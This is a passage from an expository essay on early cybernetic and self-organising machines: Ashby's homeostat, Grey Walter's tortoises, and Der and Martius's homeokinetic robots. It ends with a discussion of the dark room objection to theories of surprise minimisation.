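Ashby thought that such a system also needs much less from its designer. To stabilise an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables, the designer must set at least a thousand parameters correctly, whereas an ultrastable one needs only about six specifications by his count. The homeostat's designer supplied the central position as the target, the 45-degree limit, the waiting time and the range of random values. The machine found the direction and strength of the connections itself, which is a real but modest difference from the thermostat.

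Ashby believed that living things adapt in the same way. One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. The biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings let a stream of carmine particles into the water around it. At first the animal carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, briefly reversed the water current it makes for feeding, and contracted into its tube, where it escaped the particles but couldn't feed. The particles were still arriving each time it came out, so it eventually broke loose and swam away to form a new tube elsewhere.

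Ashby saw a close resemblance between *Stentor* and an ultrastable system, which changes its behaviour until something works. I think the resemblance is looser, because *Stentor* usually goes through its reactions in much the same order and tries those that take less effort before it abandons its tube. Evolution presumably helped shape this order, which a table of random numbers lacks.

### Reversed connections and joined magnets

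Ashby tested the homeostat by interfering with it. In the simplest trial, he used a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet kept moving away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

He then let two units act on each other. He controlled the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand and left the return connection to a switch. The pair is stable only if, when magnet 1 moves, unit 2 pushes it back in the opposite direction. After Ashby reversed his connection, unit 2 pushed magnet 1 further in the direction it was already moving, and both magnets moved further and further from the centre. The switch settled on a value that reversed the return connection, which cancelled Ashby's reversal.

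In a stranger test with three units, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This made the machine unstable, and it went through new settings until it found a stable one. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

The fibre is a better test of the homeostat than a change in the weather is of a thermostat, because it altered how the parts affected one another. Ashby also thought of it only after he had built the machine, so no one could have wired in the right response beforehand. But he warned against being too impressed. The search can stop only at settings that are stable under the current conditions, which include the fibre, so any settings it stops at will suit the fibre.

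Ashby also repeatedly reversed one connection, so that the machine alternated between two environments. It discarded settings until it reached one that was stable in both. He compared this to the way a snake moves, which works in both undergrowth and water.

### "The Thinking Machine"

The homeostat briefly gained modest fame. Haug recounts that magazines and radio programmes promoted it as an "artificial brain", and Wiener counted ultrastability among the great philosophical contributions of the day. Ashby had sought public interest, but he wrote in a private notebook that he did not like this sort of success.

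Time's *Science* column covered the homeostat in 1949 under the headline "The Thinking Machine". It reported Ashby's opinion that the machine was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed. Ashby said that, unlike calculating machines, which merely took orders, the homeostat really thought, at least in the sense that it acted on its own when its situation changed. The magazine remarked that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower do that too. Ashby replied that his machine acted in a more complicated way and adjusted to a wider range of circumstances.

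He could have given a better answer by comparing the homeostat with a compass needle. A disturbed needle swings back to north, but if somebody reverses its magnetisation, it points south from then on. The homeostat can recover from a reversal because it changes the rule by which it responds. It therefore differs in kind from the seesaw, though calling this thought would be an exaggeration.

Ashby also told Time that the method for making such a machine play chess was "now clear", although he didn't know how long it would take. But according to his own book, the homeostat can't adapt to an environment with sudden discontinuities, which gives reason to doubt his claim. If some harmless-looking position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them all out of place, the machine would do nothing to avoid that position. Chess presents a similar problem, because many harmless-looking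 moves lose the game.

Ashby listed several such failures in *Design for a Brain* and counted them in favour of his theory, because he was trying to copy the living brain and wanted his machine to fail where brains fail. An ultrastable system does nothing about a danger that doesn't trigger its switches, and animals are likewise defenceless against a poison without taste or smell. He also cited a seven-year-old girl, born unable to feel pain, whose mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. These parallels are striking but weak evidence that brains work like homeostats, because anything that learns only from warning signals, whatever its mechanism, will miss a danger that doesn't give any.

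In March 1952 Ashby presented the homeostat in New York at the ninth Macy conference, part of a series where cyberneticists from many fields debated each other's work. He proposed treating the environment as a mathematical operator, E, so that the organism's problem was to turn its brain into the inverse, E⁻¹. He asked whether E could be rigorously defined when the system was strongly non-linear and contained delays. Julian Bigelow, who had co-written a paper with Wiener in 1943, answered that in general it could not.

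Bigelow also pressed Ashby on learning. He accepted that the machine found a solution, but asked how finding an equilibrium at random was comparable to an animal learning a maze. The anatomist J. Z. Young added that a system that has learned something should have different properties afterwards.

The homeostat does meet Young's condition in a limited sense. After a search its switches are in new positions, so it responds differently to the next push. But if it adapts to environment A, then to B, and then returns to A, it has to search all over again. Ashby admitted this in his book, and noted that a child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two. He also admitted that the machine fails completely until it succeeds completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Bigelow's doubt seems right to me, because the homeostat keeps only the result of its latest search.

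Some of the dispute is over what "adaptation" means. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry*, a book review by an admirer of Ashby, describes him as trying to show that homeostasis and trial-and-error learning are the same. It calls his definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that he used the word in his own peculiar sense. The homeostat adapts if adaptation just means keeping the essential variables within limits, but Bigelow and Young were asking for more than that.

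### Grey Walter's sleeping machine and his tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, made a different complaint in his book *The Living Brain*, where he gave the homeostat the mock Latin name *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine. He compared it to a cat or dog by the fireside that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. The comparison is fair, because when all four magnets are at the centre, every current is zero and nothing happens until someone pushes a magnet or alters a connection.

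Walter preferred machines that moved about. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to the same book, explained how he had constructed the first two of his "tortoises", wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie, around 1948. Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, points out that each of them had in effect only two nerve cells. A few rules linked the light level to two motors:

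- In the dark, the drive motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the tortoise roamed around and scanned for light.
- In moderate light, the drive motor ran at full speed and the steering motor switched off, so it headed for the light.
- In strong light, the drive motor ran at full speed and the steering motor at half speed, so it kept scanning and might go off towards another lamp.

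The shell worked as a touch sensor and made the tortoise back away from walls and furniture. Because the tortoise carried a small lamp, it approached its reflection in a mirror, bumped into it, retreated and came back. Asaro adds that when its batteries ran low, it went to a bright light over its hutch, recharged through contacts in its wheels, and set off again. It thus had an essential variable to maintain, its battery charge, but it didn't come to rest when the charge was satisfactory.

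Walter had built in this restlessness with a rule that sent the tortoise exploring in darkness, without any disturbance to prompt it. But the tortoise couldn't change its rules. If someone had wired its steering to turn it away from moderate light, it would presumably have avoided its hutch until its batteries were flat. A homeostat might have corrected the wiring, but would then have stayed where it was. Walter later designed a separate learning circuit, CORA, based on Pavlov's experiments with dogs. Boden explains that a tortoise with this circuit and a sound sensor would learn to come to a whistle that had repeatedly sounded just before a flash of light.

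Ashby had considered a mobile homeostat that would seek bright places. Battle tested the idea in simulation in *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, using the original design to control a robot. Battle describes a later, physical robot in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. Two homeostat units drove its two motors, and four sensors detected light from a single lamp. Its main essential variable was the light level. Every three seconds the program checked whether the essential variables were in bounds, and if they weren't, it picked new random connections. Settings that lasted a full minute counted as stable.

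The robot found many stable solutions, but a lot of them made it spin on the spot. Battle remarks that staying still is often the easiest way to keep the illumination constant. One set of connections instead sent the robot round the lamp in reverse, about once every 6.7 seconds. To an observer this looks much more purposeful than spinning, but both worked equally well as solutions, since either one kept the variables in bounds and ended the search. Later roboticists tried to get continued movement from the stabilising principle itself, under the name homeokinesis.

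Ashby's own machine could also reduce a disturbance's effect on itself without moving away from it. In one trial, he repeatedly pushed the magnet of unit 1 through the same angle, and the effect reached unit 2 through unit 2's switch. Whenever the push drove magnet 2 past its limit, the switch moved to a new value. After the fourth change, the value let only a small effect through, and the switch stayed there. Ashby compared this to habituation, in which animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. A snail, for example, withdraws into its shell when someone taps its support, but stops reacting after enough light taps. He reasoned that a large response tends to destroy the connections that produced it, while a small one leaves them intact.

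This may well be part of how habituation saves an animal from reacting to every harmless tap. But the switch discarded connections because they moved the magnet too much, regardless of whether their influence was harmless or informative. An animal that treated all its senses this way could end up calm but poorly informed about its surroundings.

### Ten parts and 1,024 seconds

Ashby thought the worst problem was time. He imagined a system of N parts, each with a probability p of becoming stable in any given second, independently of the others. If the system succeeds only when all the parts are stable in the same second, its chance of success each second is p multiplied by itself N times, and the average wait is

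T₁ = 1/pᴺ

If the parts become stable one after another, and each part keeps its success while the next one is still trying, the waits add up to

T₂ = N/p

If all the parts try at the same time and each keeps its success, the average wait is of the order of

T₃ = 1/p

If a system has ten parts, each with an even chance of succeeding per second, the chance that all ten succeed in the same second is 1 in 2¹⁰, so the average wait is 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the parts succeed one after another, each takes 2 seconds on average, and the whole system takes 20. If they all try at once and keep their successes, Ashby's approximation gives 2 seconds, but the exact average is nearer 5 because the system has to wait for the slowest part.

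The gap grows very quickly. For a thousand parts with the same odds, Ashby calculated that simultaneous success would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. He put the other two waits at about eight minutes and half a second. He seems to have multiplied by p in those two cases instead of dividing by it, since his formulas give 33 minutes and 2 seconds, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The homeostat does badly in this comparison because every unit affects every other one. A connection that suits unit 1 may stop suiting it as soon as unit 3 changes. Four units can still find a stable setting, but Ashby put the number of nerve cells in a human brain at ten billion. He wrote that if we had to wait for a single setting that gave us all our adult abilities at once, we would wait for ever.

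The same arithmetic applies to environments. Suppose each setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any one environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find a setting for a single environment. It will then take about 100 seconds to find a setting that suits three environments, and 3.2 billion centuries to find one that suits twenty. So animals can't cope with many different situations the way the machine copes with two alternating environments, by finding one setting that suits them all.

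Ashby's remedy was to make the parts partly independent, so that each could keep any adaptation it had reached. He compared this to the growth of a crystal. The billions of molecules in a visible crystal would never all fall into place at once, but they can join one at a time after it has started to form. A system of separate ultrastable parts would improve gradually and keep its earlier adaptations, neither of which the homeostat could do.

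If the parts of a system are completely separate, however, learning in one part doesn't carry over to the others. In an experiment that Ashby cites, the experimenter alternately placed pieces of meat and of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of a sea anemone's mouth. After eight or ten trials the anemone accepted only the meat. When the experimenter moved to the other side, it took in the paper again and had to relearn the difference. Some tasks can't be done by separate parts at all. In chewing, for example, the right tongue movement depends on what the teeth are doing at that moment. Ashby therefore looked for systems whose parts are independent at some times and connected at others, and spent the rest of the book on them.

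The calculation also assumes that each part has its own test of success. That's reasonable for a magnet with a 45-degree limit, but the engine driver's nerve cells have no such test, because a muscle movement is right or wrong only in combination with others. To keep partial successes there, a system needs a signal that it is getting closer before it completes the whole task.

### From staying in bounds to surviving

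Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, argues that the homeostat failed to scale up because it searched at random. Yoshida keeps Ashby's ambition of a general-purpose machine that learns to stabilise its essential variables in any environment, but restates the objective as maximising the agent's probability of surviving over many steps. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward in the long run. Yoshida derives the reward mathematically from the survival objective, so eating and avoiding poison don't need separate rewards. In the experiments, the agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable, including in environments where they had to use visual input.

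Reinforcement learning can build on partial success, which the homeostat's stepping switches couldn't do. An action that slightly improves the agent's prospects becomes slightly more likely, and the agent doesn't have to discard its other habits each time something goes wrong.

The longer horizon also changes what an agent does when its needs are currently met. Suppose an animal in a burrow has enough food for five days, and a trip to fetch another ten days' supply carries a 2% risk of death. If only tomorrow counts, it should stay in the burrow, where it is certain to survive. Over ten days, it will starve if it stays but has a 98% chance of surviving if it makes the trip. An agent that maximises ten-day survival therefore goes out while it still has food, whereas a homeostat would do nothing until its reserves had crossed the limit.

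Someone still has to decide which variables are essential and how survival depends on them. The agent's activity also depends on its circumstances. If the burrow already held ten days' food, the trip would only add risk, so the same calculation would favour staying in.

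## Robots that learn to keep their sensations predictable

In *The Playful Machine*, Der and Martius (2011) ask why a robot with unlimited electricity, varied surroundings and no task should do anything at all. Ralf Der and his colleagues in Leipzig had worked on this question since the late 1990s. They wanted a rule that refers only to the robot's own sensors and motors, so that nobody has to supply a goal. One rule they tried was that the robot should act to keep its sensor readings predictable.

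### A controller and a self-model

These robots have a controller, which turns sensor values into motor commands, and a self-model, which predicts the next sensor values. Der and Liebscher, in *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, describe a cycle that runs roughly like this:

1. The robot reads its sensors.
2. The controller computes a motor command from the readings, using a set of adjustable weights.
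3. The self-model predicts what the sensors will read next.
4. The robot moves and reads its sensors again. The prediction error is the squared difference between the new readings and the predicted ones.
5. The robot adjusts the weights of both the model and the controller slightly, in the direction that reduces the error.

As in active inference, the robot can reduce the error by changing either its predictions or its behaviour. Der and Liebscher made the controller learn much faster than the model, so the robot mostly fits its behaviour to its predictions. In their first experiments the model didn't learn at all. It always predicted that every reading would stay the same, so the prediction error was how much the readings changed from one step to the next.

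### Following a wall, balancing a ball, doing nothing

Der and Liebscher tested this on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. They fixed its forward speed, and the controller, a single artificial neuron, set only how sharply the robot turned. To find out which way to change the neuron's weights, they added a small, rapid wiggle to its input. If the readings changed more when the wiggle pushed the robot left, the learning rule made the robot turn less to the left in response to those readings.

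The Khepera learned several useful behaviours within a few minutes. Driving parallel to a wall gives the robot nearly constant sensor readings, and it learned to follow the wall after the trainer had started it a few times at a suitable angle. It adapted quickly when moved from the inside of one circular wall to the outside of another. In another trial, somebody held a table-tennis ball in front of the moving robot. After about 40 centimetres, the robot could keep the ball between its front sensors without help, and it learned to do this even with a damaged front sensor.

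The robot's adaptation to the damaged sensor is the most impressive result, because it found weights that suited a body its designers hadn't planned for. The homeostat's adaptation to Ashby's glass fibre is impressive for the same reason. But the trainer chose the ball and the angle to the wall, and the designers chose the forward speed. The speed matters most, because it prevented the robot from stopping, which would have been the easiest way to keep its readings constant.

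Without such a push from outside, Der and Liebscher write, the trivial "do nothing" behaviour prevails. The book calls this the "lazy robot effect" and explains that doing nothing has perfectly predictable consequences, at least in a static environment. A robot that stands still in an empty room has a prediction error close to zero, so it has nothing left to learn. The dark room problem raises the same difficulty for theories of the brain.

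Der and Liebscher support the claim with this argument, not with a count of how many robots stopped. The argument is strong for a static room but weaker elsewhere. If people keep walking past, a robot's readings change even when it stands still, and it may have to act or leave to steady them. Der and Martius accordingly say that their robots end up doing nothing "in most cases", meaning those in paradise.

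One could add a separate drive for activity, as the fixed speed effectively did. Der and Martius changed the objective instead. The book's chapter on this remedy, *A General Approach to Self-Organization*, argues that a robot whose objective is to keep things under control can't develop its own drive to explore, because that objective makes the controller minimise the future effects of every unpredictable disturbance.

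### The time-loop error

Homeokinesis is Der's name for a dynamic counterpart of homeostasis, in which a robot stays in a regime of controlled movement instead of returning to rest. The robot still learns from the mismatch between its model and what happens, but it measures the mismatch backwards in time. The measure is how well the robot could work out the previous sensor reading from the current one, rather than how far the next reading is from the prediction.

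Take a robot with one sensor and one motor, such as a cart that measures its own speed. The controller turns the current reading x into a command, and the model predicts the next reading from that command. Together they give a prediction ψ(x). The actual next reading is

x′ = ψ(x) + ξ

where ξ is the model error. The loop sensitivity L is the slope of ψ, which tells us how much the predicted next reading changes when the current one changes by a small amount.

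Now let x̂ be the earlier reading from which the model would have predicted x′ exactly, so that ψ(x̂) = x′. For small differences, ψ(x̂) is approximately ψ(x) + L(x̂ − x). Setting this equal to ψ(x) + ξ gives L(x̂ − x) = ξ, so the reconstructed reading misses the true one by ξ/L. The time-loop error is the square of this:

(ξ/L)²

Suppose that the cart's reading is 0.3 and the model error is 0.01. If the model multiplies each reading by L, and L is 0.1, it predicts 0.03. The next reading is then 0.04, and running the model backwards from it gives an earlier reading of 0.4. This reconstruction is wrong by 0.1, so the time-loop error, which is the square of that difference, is 0.01. If L is 1, the model predicts 0.3, the next reading is 0.31, and the reconstruction is wrong by 0.01. The time-loop error is then 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. The ordinary prediction error, also squared, is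 0.0001 in both cases, so minimising it would not favour either value of L.

A good regulator does badly by this measure because it brings its variable to the same value whatever the disturbance. The next reading then depends very little on the previous one, so L is close to zero and the time-loop error is very large. The error can be reduced only by making the model error smaller or the loop more sensitive, and reducing the model error again favours predictable behaviour.

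### Leaving stillness, and staying within limits

When L is below 1, deviations die out. If L is 0.5, a jolt that makes the cart move at 0.1 leaves it at 0.05 one step later, then at 0.025, and soon at rest. When L is above 1, the cart speeds up after the same jolt. Learning increases L, so after a while standing still becomes unstable, and an accidental slip of the wheels starts the cart moving. Whether it goes forwards or backwards depends on noise.

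Der and Liebscher derive the learning rule for the simplest case, where the prediction is cx and the sensitivity is just c. At each step c grows by

εξ²/c³

where ε is the learning rate. The growth depends on the model error. With a learning rate of 1, raising c from 0.5 to 1 takes about 2,300 steps if the error is always 0.01, and about 590 if it is 0.02. If the error were exactly zero, c would never change and a resting robot would stay at rest. Homeokinesis thus needs a little unpredictability to get started, though real wheels always provide some.

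In this linear version, c and the speed would both grow forever. The real controller uses a neuron whose output is tanh(cx + H), where H is an adjustable bias. The function tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1, so the motor command has a ceiling. Near the ceiling, a change in the reading hardly changes the command, and the sensitivity falls:

L = c(1 − y²)

Here y is the neuron's output. With y at 0.99, even a c of 10 gives a sensitivity of only 0.2. Increasing c further would increase the time-loop error, so the learning rule starts to reduce c. Without noise and with H held at zero, c settles at about 1.19, and the cart drives at a steady speed of about 65% of its maximum.

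H doesn't stay at zero, however. While the cart drives forwards, the learning rule lowers H until the cart reverses. H then rises until the cart drives forwards again. The change is much quicker at an obstacle, because the wheels don't turn as commanded. This makes the model error jump, and the size of each learning step grows with the square of that error. Der and Liebscher report that their robots reversed almost immediately and didn't get stuck in corners.

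The time-loop error is lowest when the cart stands perfectly still with a very large c, since y is then zero and L equals c. The cart can't stay still, though, because the smallest slip sends it off at full speed. So the robot moves because learning has made rest impossible to maintain, not because moving has the lowest error or because it wants to explore.

### A sphere, a snake and a humanoid

The same method works for robots with many sensors, but L becomes a matrix, with an entry for the effect of each current reading on each next one. One of the simpler examples is a spherical robot that Der, Hesse and Martius describe in *Self-organization of sensorimotor coordination*. It moves by shifting internal weights along three perpendicular axes, and its sensors measure only how those axes tilt. At the start it does nothing and has no information about its body. They report that it comes to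 roll on level ground in the most stable ways, switches between them without an outside signal, and finds a different way of rolling in a bowl.

Martius, Hesse and Herrmann (2010) recorded the strength of a simulated sphere's motor oscillations and its time-loop error as ten-second averages. The sphere rolled about each of its three axes in turn, keeping one weight still, and sometimes rotated briefly about other, unstable axes. The evidence for the rolling therefore doesn't rest on video alone. But a sphere rolls very easily, and the book acknowledges that quite simple feedback controllers can make it do so. With homeokinesis, the robot finds the ways of rolling by itself and doesn't stay with one of them.

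*A Sensor-Based Learning Algorithm for the Self-Organization of Robot Behavior* (Hesse, Martius and colleagues, 2009) provides the best measurements here, from a simulated snake made of ten heavy balls. Only the head had a motor, which was too weak to drag the tail freely. The controller's only input was the head's speed in two directions. For the first 18,000 steps, about three minutes of simulated time, these speeds fluctuated around zero while the controller became more sensitive. Then the controller began to amplify the swaying of the body, and the speeds rose sharply. The whole snake ended up stiff and spinning about its centre, with the front balls rolling one way and the rear ones the other.

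Hesse and colleagues plotted the sensor values, motor values and weights throughout the run. After the spinning began, the controller's weights fell again, since it takes less force to keep the snake spinning than to get it started. The strength of the whole loop settled slightly above the value at which stillness becomes unstable, as expected from the calculation for the cart. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as the theory describes, though it comes from a single simulated run.

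Der's humanoids are more spectacular, but he measured little about them. *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis* (Der, 2008) describes a simulated figure with 15 degrees of freedom whose sensors measure only its joint angles. Alone on a flat floor, it occasionally did the splits, rolled over or did something like push-ups. Two of them in a narrow arena got into positions that looked like wrestling. Der calls his account phenomenological and far from scientifically conclusive, which seems right, because anyone who watches limbs move about for hours will recognise some of the poses.

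None of these robots retains the behaviours it finds. The weights change about as fast as the behaviour does, so Hesse and colleagues prefer to call the process adaptation rather than learning. The homeostat had a similar weakness. Der tried to solve the problem by giving the humanoid a second, larger network, which could store patterns of movement and retrain the first network on them. Push-ups then became more frequent. But after 10 to 20 hours the robot showed fewer kinds of movement than before, though each lasted longer. Der allows that this may count as development but describes the result as preliminary.

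### Later controllers

Homeokinesis involves inverting the matrix L, which is awkward when L is close to zero in some direction. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, avoid this by using predictive information instead, which measures how much past readings reveal about future ones. This also addresses the problem of the lazy robot, because a sensor that never changes is perfectly predictable but has zero predictive information, as there is no uncertainty for past readings to reduce. A sensor with eight equally likely readings also scores zero if each reading is independent of the last, but scores 3 bits if each reading determines the next. A robot that maximises predictive information therefore needs readings that are both varied and predictable.

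In *The world as its own best controller* (2016), Der and Martius moved to a still simpler rule and a more difficult body, a robot arm whose motors pull on tendons through springs. The controller continually tracks how changes in each sensor relate to changes in the others a moment later, and sets its weights to match. Der and Martius report that the arm began to shake an attached half-filled bottle in time with the sloshing water, and that it swung a weight hanging from its tip in a circle.

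Der and Martius rescale the weights to a fixed overall strength, and the arm moves spontaneously only if that strength is above a threshold of about 1. An engineer chooses the strength here, whereas under homeokinesis the robot reached its threshold by learning. Anyone can stop the arm by holding it. When its sensor readings don't change, the controller has no changes to amplify, so stillness is one of the states where the system can settle. Der and Martius explain that the arm doesn't stop because its motors are weak.

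Behaviour that looks exploratory is weak evidence for any particular learning principle, including homeokinesis, because simpler systems can also produce it. *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (Sándor, Jahn and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated barrel-shaped robot with a single neuron. At certain settings, its motor works only when the barrel is already rolling, and the barrel then keeps up a regular motion. A neutral signal could produce exploratory behaviour through its timing alone. *Kick control* (Sándor, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that has no distance or contact sensors but still reverses direction by itself when it interacts with its surroundings. The paper explains such behaviour by the stable patterns that neurons, body and environment settle into together.

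### Playful, goal-oriented, vengeful

Der's descriptions are often careful. In a short statement titled *Homeokinesis*, he writes of "seemingly goal-oriented" behaviour, and in the paper with Liebscher he says that an "uninformed observer" would take the robot to be feeling obstacles through its wheels. That observer would be nearly right, because the wheel readings do carry information about the obstacle and the robot responds to it. But the observer would be wrong to add that the robot turns round in order to get past.

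A simulated dog in Der's 2008 paper shows how easily one can attribute purpose to a robot's movements. Der put the dog inside three concentric squares with barriers of increasing height. It soon got over the innermost barrier, spent a long time at the second with its legs moving back and forth across the top, and climbed over the third about an hour after the start. Der states that the dog has no aim of getting over any barrier and often goes back. In his view, its movements keep it in close contact with the barrier, which makes a crossing more likely. Yet a caption describes the dog as cautious and slowly probing different possibilities.

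Der's explanation is plausible, and someone could test it by starting the dog outside the barriers. If it climbs in about as often as other dogs climb out, the viewer was reading escape into its movements. The same goes for a simulated snake that sometimes shot out of a narrow pit, since a body that keeps trying new movements will come out of a pit now and then. Der proposes using this as a rescue mode for stuck robots, and it could work well even if the robot has no notion of being stuck.

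"Playful" is a fairer word than "goal-oriented" for these robots, because nobody gave them a task and their movements are varied and suited to their bodies. But Rolf Pfeifer, who wrote the book's foreword, mentions the common hypothesis that play lets an animal safely practise skills for serious use later. A robot that overwrites its weights every few minutes gains little from practice unless somebody saves those weights. Der and Martius suggest saving them and having people pick out the useful movements afterwards, so part of play's value would again come from outside the robot.

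People who interact with the robots get an even stronger impression of a mind. In the 2016 experiments, a user tried to move the arm by hand in a regular pattern. At first it resisted and seemed to have a will of its own, but it soon followed and eventually kept up the movement by itself. In *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots*, Der and Martius describe a video where one simulated humanoid appears to beat another, which later hits the first on the head as if in revenge. They say nobody put such intentions into the robots and none can be found in their controllers.

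Der and Martius draw a bolder conclusion from the arm's behaviour at a wheel. After the experimenters attached the arm to a crank, tightened a loose connection and gave it a push, it kept turning the wheel. Der and Martius suggest that one can call this a cognitive act if one describes cognition as a dynamic relation between agent and environment, without computation or representation. The arm meets that definition, but Watt's governor might too. They also argue that behaviour may depend much less on explicit intentions than people commonly believe. The robots show that behaviour can look intentional without any intention behind it, but showing that human behaviour is ever like this would need evidence about people.

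## The dark room: would an agent that avoids surprise hide?

Der and his colleagues found that a robot whose only objective is to keep its sensor readings predictable usually ends up doing nothing. If brains have the same objective, people and animals should presumably do something similar. The mathematician David Mumford came close to this thought in 1992, though he didn't mean it as a criticism. According to Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, Mumford likened the perfect prediction that the cortex strives for to nirvana, a state in which new stimuli hardly cause a ripple. Later critics turned the idea into an objection:

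1. An agent acts only to minimise its surprise.
2. No place offers less surprise than a dark, silent, empty room.
3. So an agent that can reach such a room will go there and stay.
4. People and most other animals don't do this, even when they can.
5. So they don't act only to minimise surprise.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender has to reject one of its assumptions about agents, rooms or animals. The assumption about animals is hard to reject, at least in the case of humans. Sun and Firestone (2020) remark in *The Dark Room Problem* that several hours in such a room would be dreadfully boring, and days or weeks unbearable.

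### The 2012 conversation

Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark debated the problem in a 2012 paper, written as a conversation in which Friston is the physicist, Thornton the information theorist and Clark the philosopher. Thornton pointed out that surprise depends on how an agent interprets what it senses. He imagined turning up for a football match and finding all the players running round the edge of the pitch. This would not be surprising at an athletics meeting, so a spectator might reinterpret the event as athletics. Thornton thought it circular to explain interpretations as a product of surprise reduction, because the spectator needs some interpretation before there is any surprise to reduce.

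We can avoid the circularity by defining surprise by how often each raw sensory reading occurs, without interpreting the readings. Thornton argued that an agent that avoids surprise in this sense should block out all its senses, or go to the nearest dark room and never move again.

Friston argued that a dark room can be surprising. He distinguished the entropy of the sensory signals, H(s), which is low in a dark room, from the average surprise under the agent's model, H(s | m), which also depends on what the agent expects. An agent that expects a rich and changing environment will find a dark room surprising and leave as soon as it can. In a later comment, which Sun and Firestone quote, he wrote that "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms".

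Friston readily accepted that creatures with other expectations would stay in the dark room. Darkness doesn't surprise animals that have evolved to live in caves. Clark agreed that the best policy for some species might be to find a dark place with food and stay there.

On this account, people leave the room because of expectations that evolution and upbringing have given them. They don't have to work out that dark rooms are bad places to live, just as a thermostat set to 20 °C doesn't have to calculate which temperature is comfortable.

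### What darkness costs before and after learning

A simple example shows how much Friston's reply depends on the agent's expectation staying fixed. Suppose the agent's model distinguishes only dark moments from light ones and gives darkness a probability of 0.05. Each dark moment then has a surprise of −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits, and each light moment 0.07 bits. The room's entropy is zero because its darkness never varies, but the agent still greatly reduces its surprise by leaving.

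Now suppose that the model learns by counting. It starts as if it had already met 1 dark moment and 19 light ones, and it takes the probability of darkness to be the share of dark moments so far. After n dark moments in a row, that probability is

(1 + n)/(20 + n)

At first the agent would still leave. But if a locked door keeps it in the room for 18 moments, the probability it assigns to darkness rises to 0.5, and after that, darkness is less surprising than light. After 930 moments the probability is 0.98. A dark moment then carries 0.03 bits of surprise and a light one carries 5.6 bits, so the agent will stay even if somebody unlocks the door.

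The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Learning brings the agent's average surprise down towards the entropy of what it senses, and no surroundings have lower entropy than a room where nothing changes. Friston's distinction between H(s) and H(s | m) therefore matters less and less as the agent's model of the room improves.

A model that is slower to change only delays this. Suppose the agent starts as if it had already experienced 1,000 dark moments and 19,000 light ones. It still assigns darkness a probability of 0.05, but it now takes 18,000 dark moments to raise that to 0.5. If each moment lasts a minute, that is twelve and a half days instead of 18 minutes. To keep the agent out of the room permanently, its expectation of light must be impossible for experience to revise, at least within its lifetime.

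In the conversation, Friston said that evolution equips agents with prior beliefs that define what is surprising, which suggests that an individual inherits them ready-made. He also said that agents update and optimise their priors to minimise free energy, because the priors are part of the model. Both remarks can be true if some priors change over generations and others within a lifetime. But then the theorist has to specify which are which, and the principle of minimising free energy doesn't seem to determine that by itself.

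### Hunger, thirst and fasting

Hunger may not drive a surprise-avoiding agent out of a dark room, though many people first assume it would. An animal that starves at a steady rate can predict its own decline, and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it. Sun and Firestone quote his prediction of what would happen if he lay with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The Brains Blog's *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) describes the same worry, that the lack of food in a dark corner is another thing the agent correctly predicts.

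A defender can reply that the dark room is predictable only to the eyes and ears. Sims describes a version of the theory in which the brain also predicts the body's internal signals, such as glucose level and temperature, and expects them to have healthy values. Hunger is then a prediction error that food corrects. This is more plausible than an inborn expectation about rooms, because bodies do regulate such variables. But on this account, as on Friston's, the room does surprise the agent, and the agent must have an expectation that evidence doesn't change.

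Sun and Firestone use the example of a glass of water to explain the difficulty. If wanting to drink is just predicting that one is drinking, a thirsty person who isn't drinking can remove the mismatch by dropping the prediction. That may well be easier than finding water, which leaves the question of why anyone would get up to look for it.

Perhaps some predictions can't change. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide action, so Sun and Firestone consider "I drink water when I'm thirsty". They then cite Klein's counterexamples, in which thirsty people don't drink because they learn that the water is unsafe, are keeping a religious fast or are on a hunger strike. These people seem to have revised the prediction that was supposed to be fixed. One could add the exceptions to the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, and after enough exceptions the prediction describes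 what people do without explaining it.

Fasting is a stronger objection to a fixed prediction about drinking than to a fixed expectation about the state of the body. Someone keeping a fast still gets thirsty, so the body's expectation of water may be unchanged while the person acts against it. Part of the reply therefore still holds, since thirst remains an error while it lasts. But the theory then has to explain what outweighs thirst without appealing to a desire to keep the fast.

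### False or trivially true

Sun and Firestone concede that an agent that predicts it won't linger in dark rooms has a reason to leave them. Their main worry is that theorists could add such a prediction whenever they need one to explain a behaviour. They compare this to a dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement, roughly the rewarding effect of past behaviour, explains what people do. Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that people talk to themselves and make music in private, and children imitate the sounds of cars, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner's answer was that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is doubtful if it means people really find each of these things rewarding, and explains nothing if it just means that they do them, since that is true of any behaviour.

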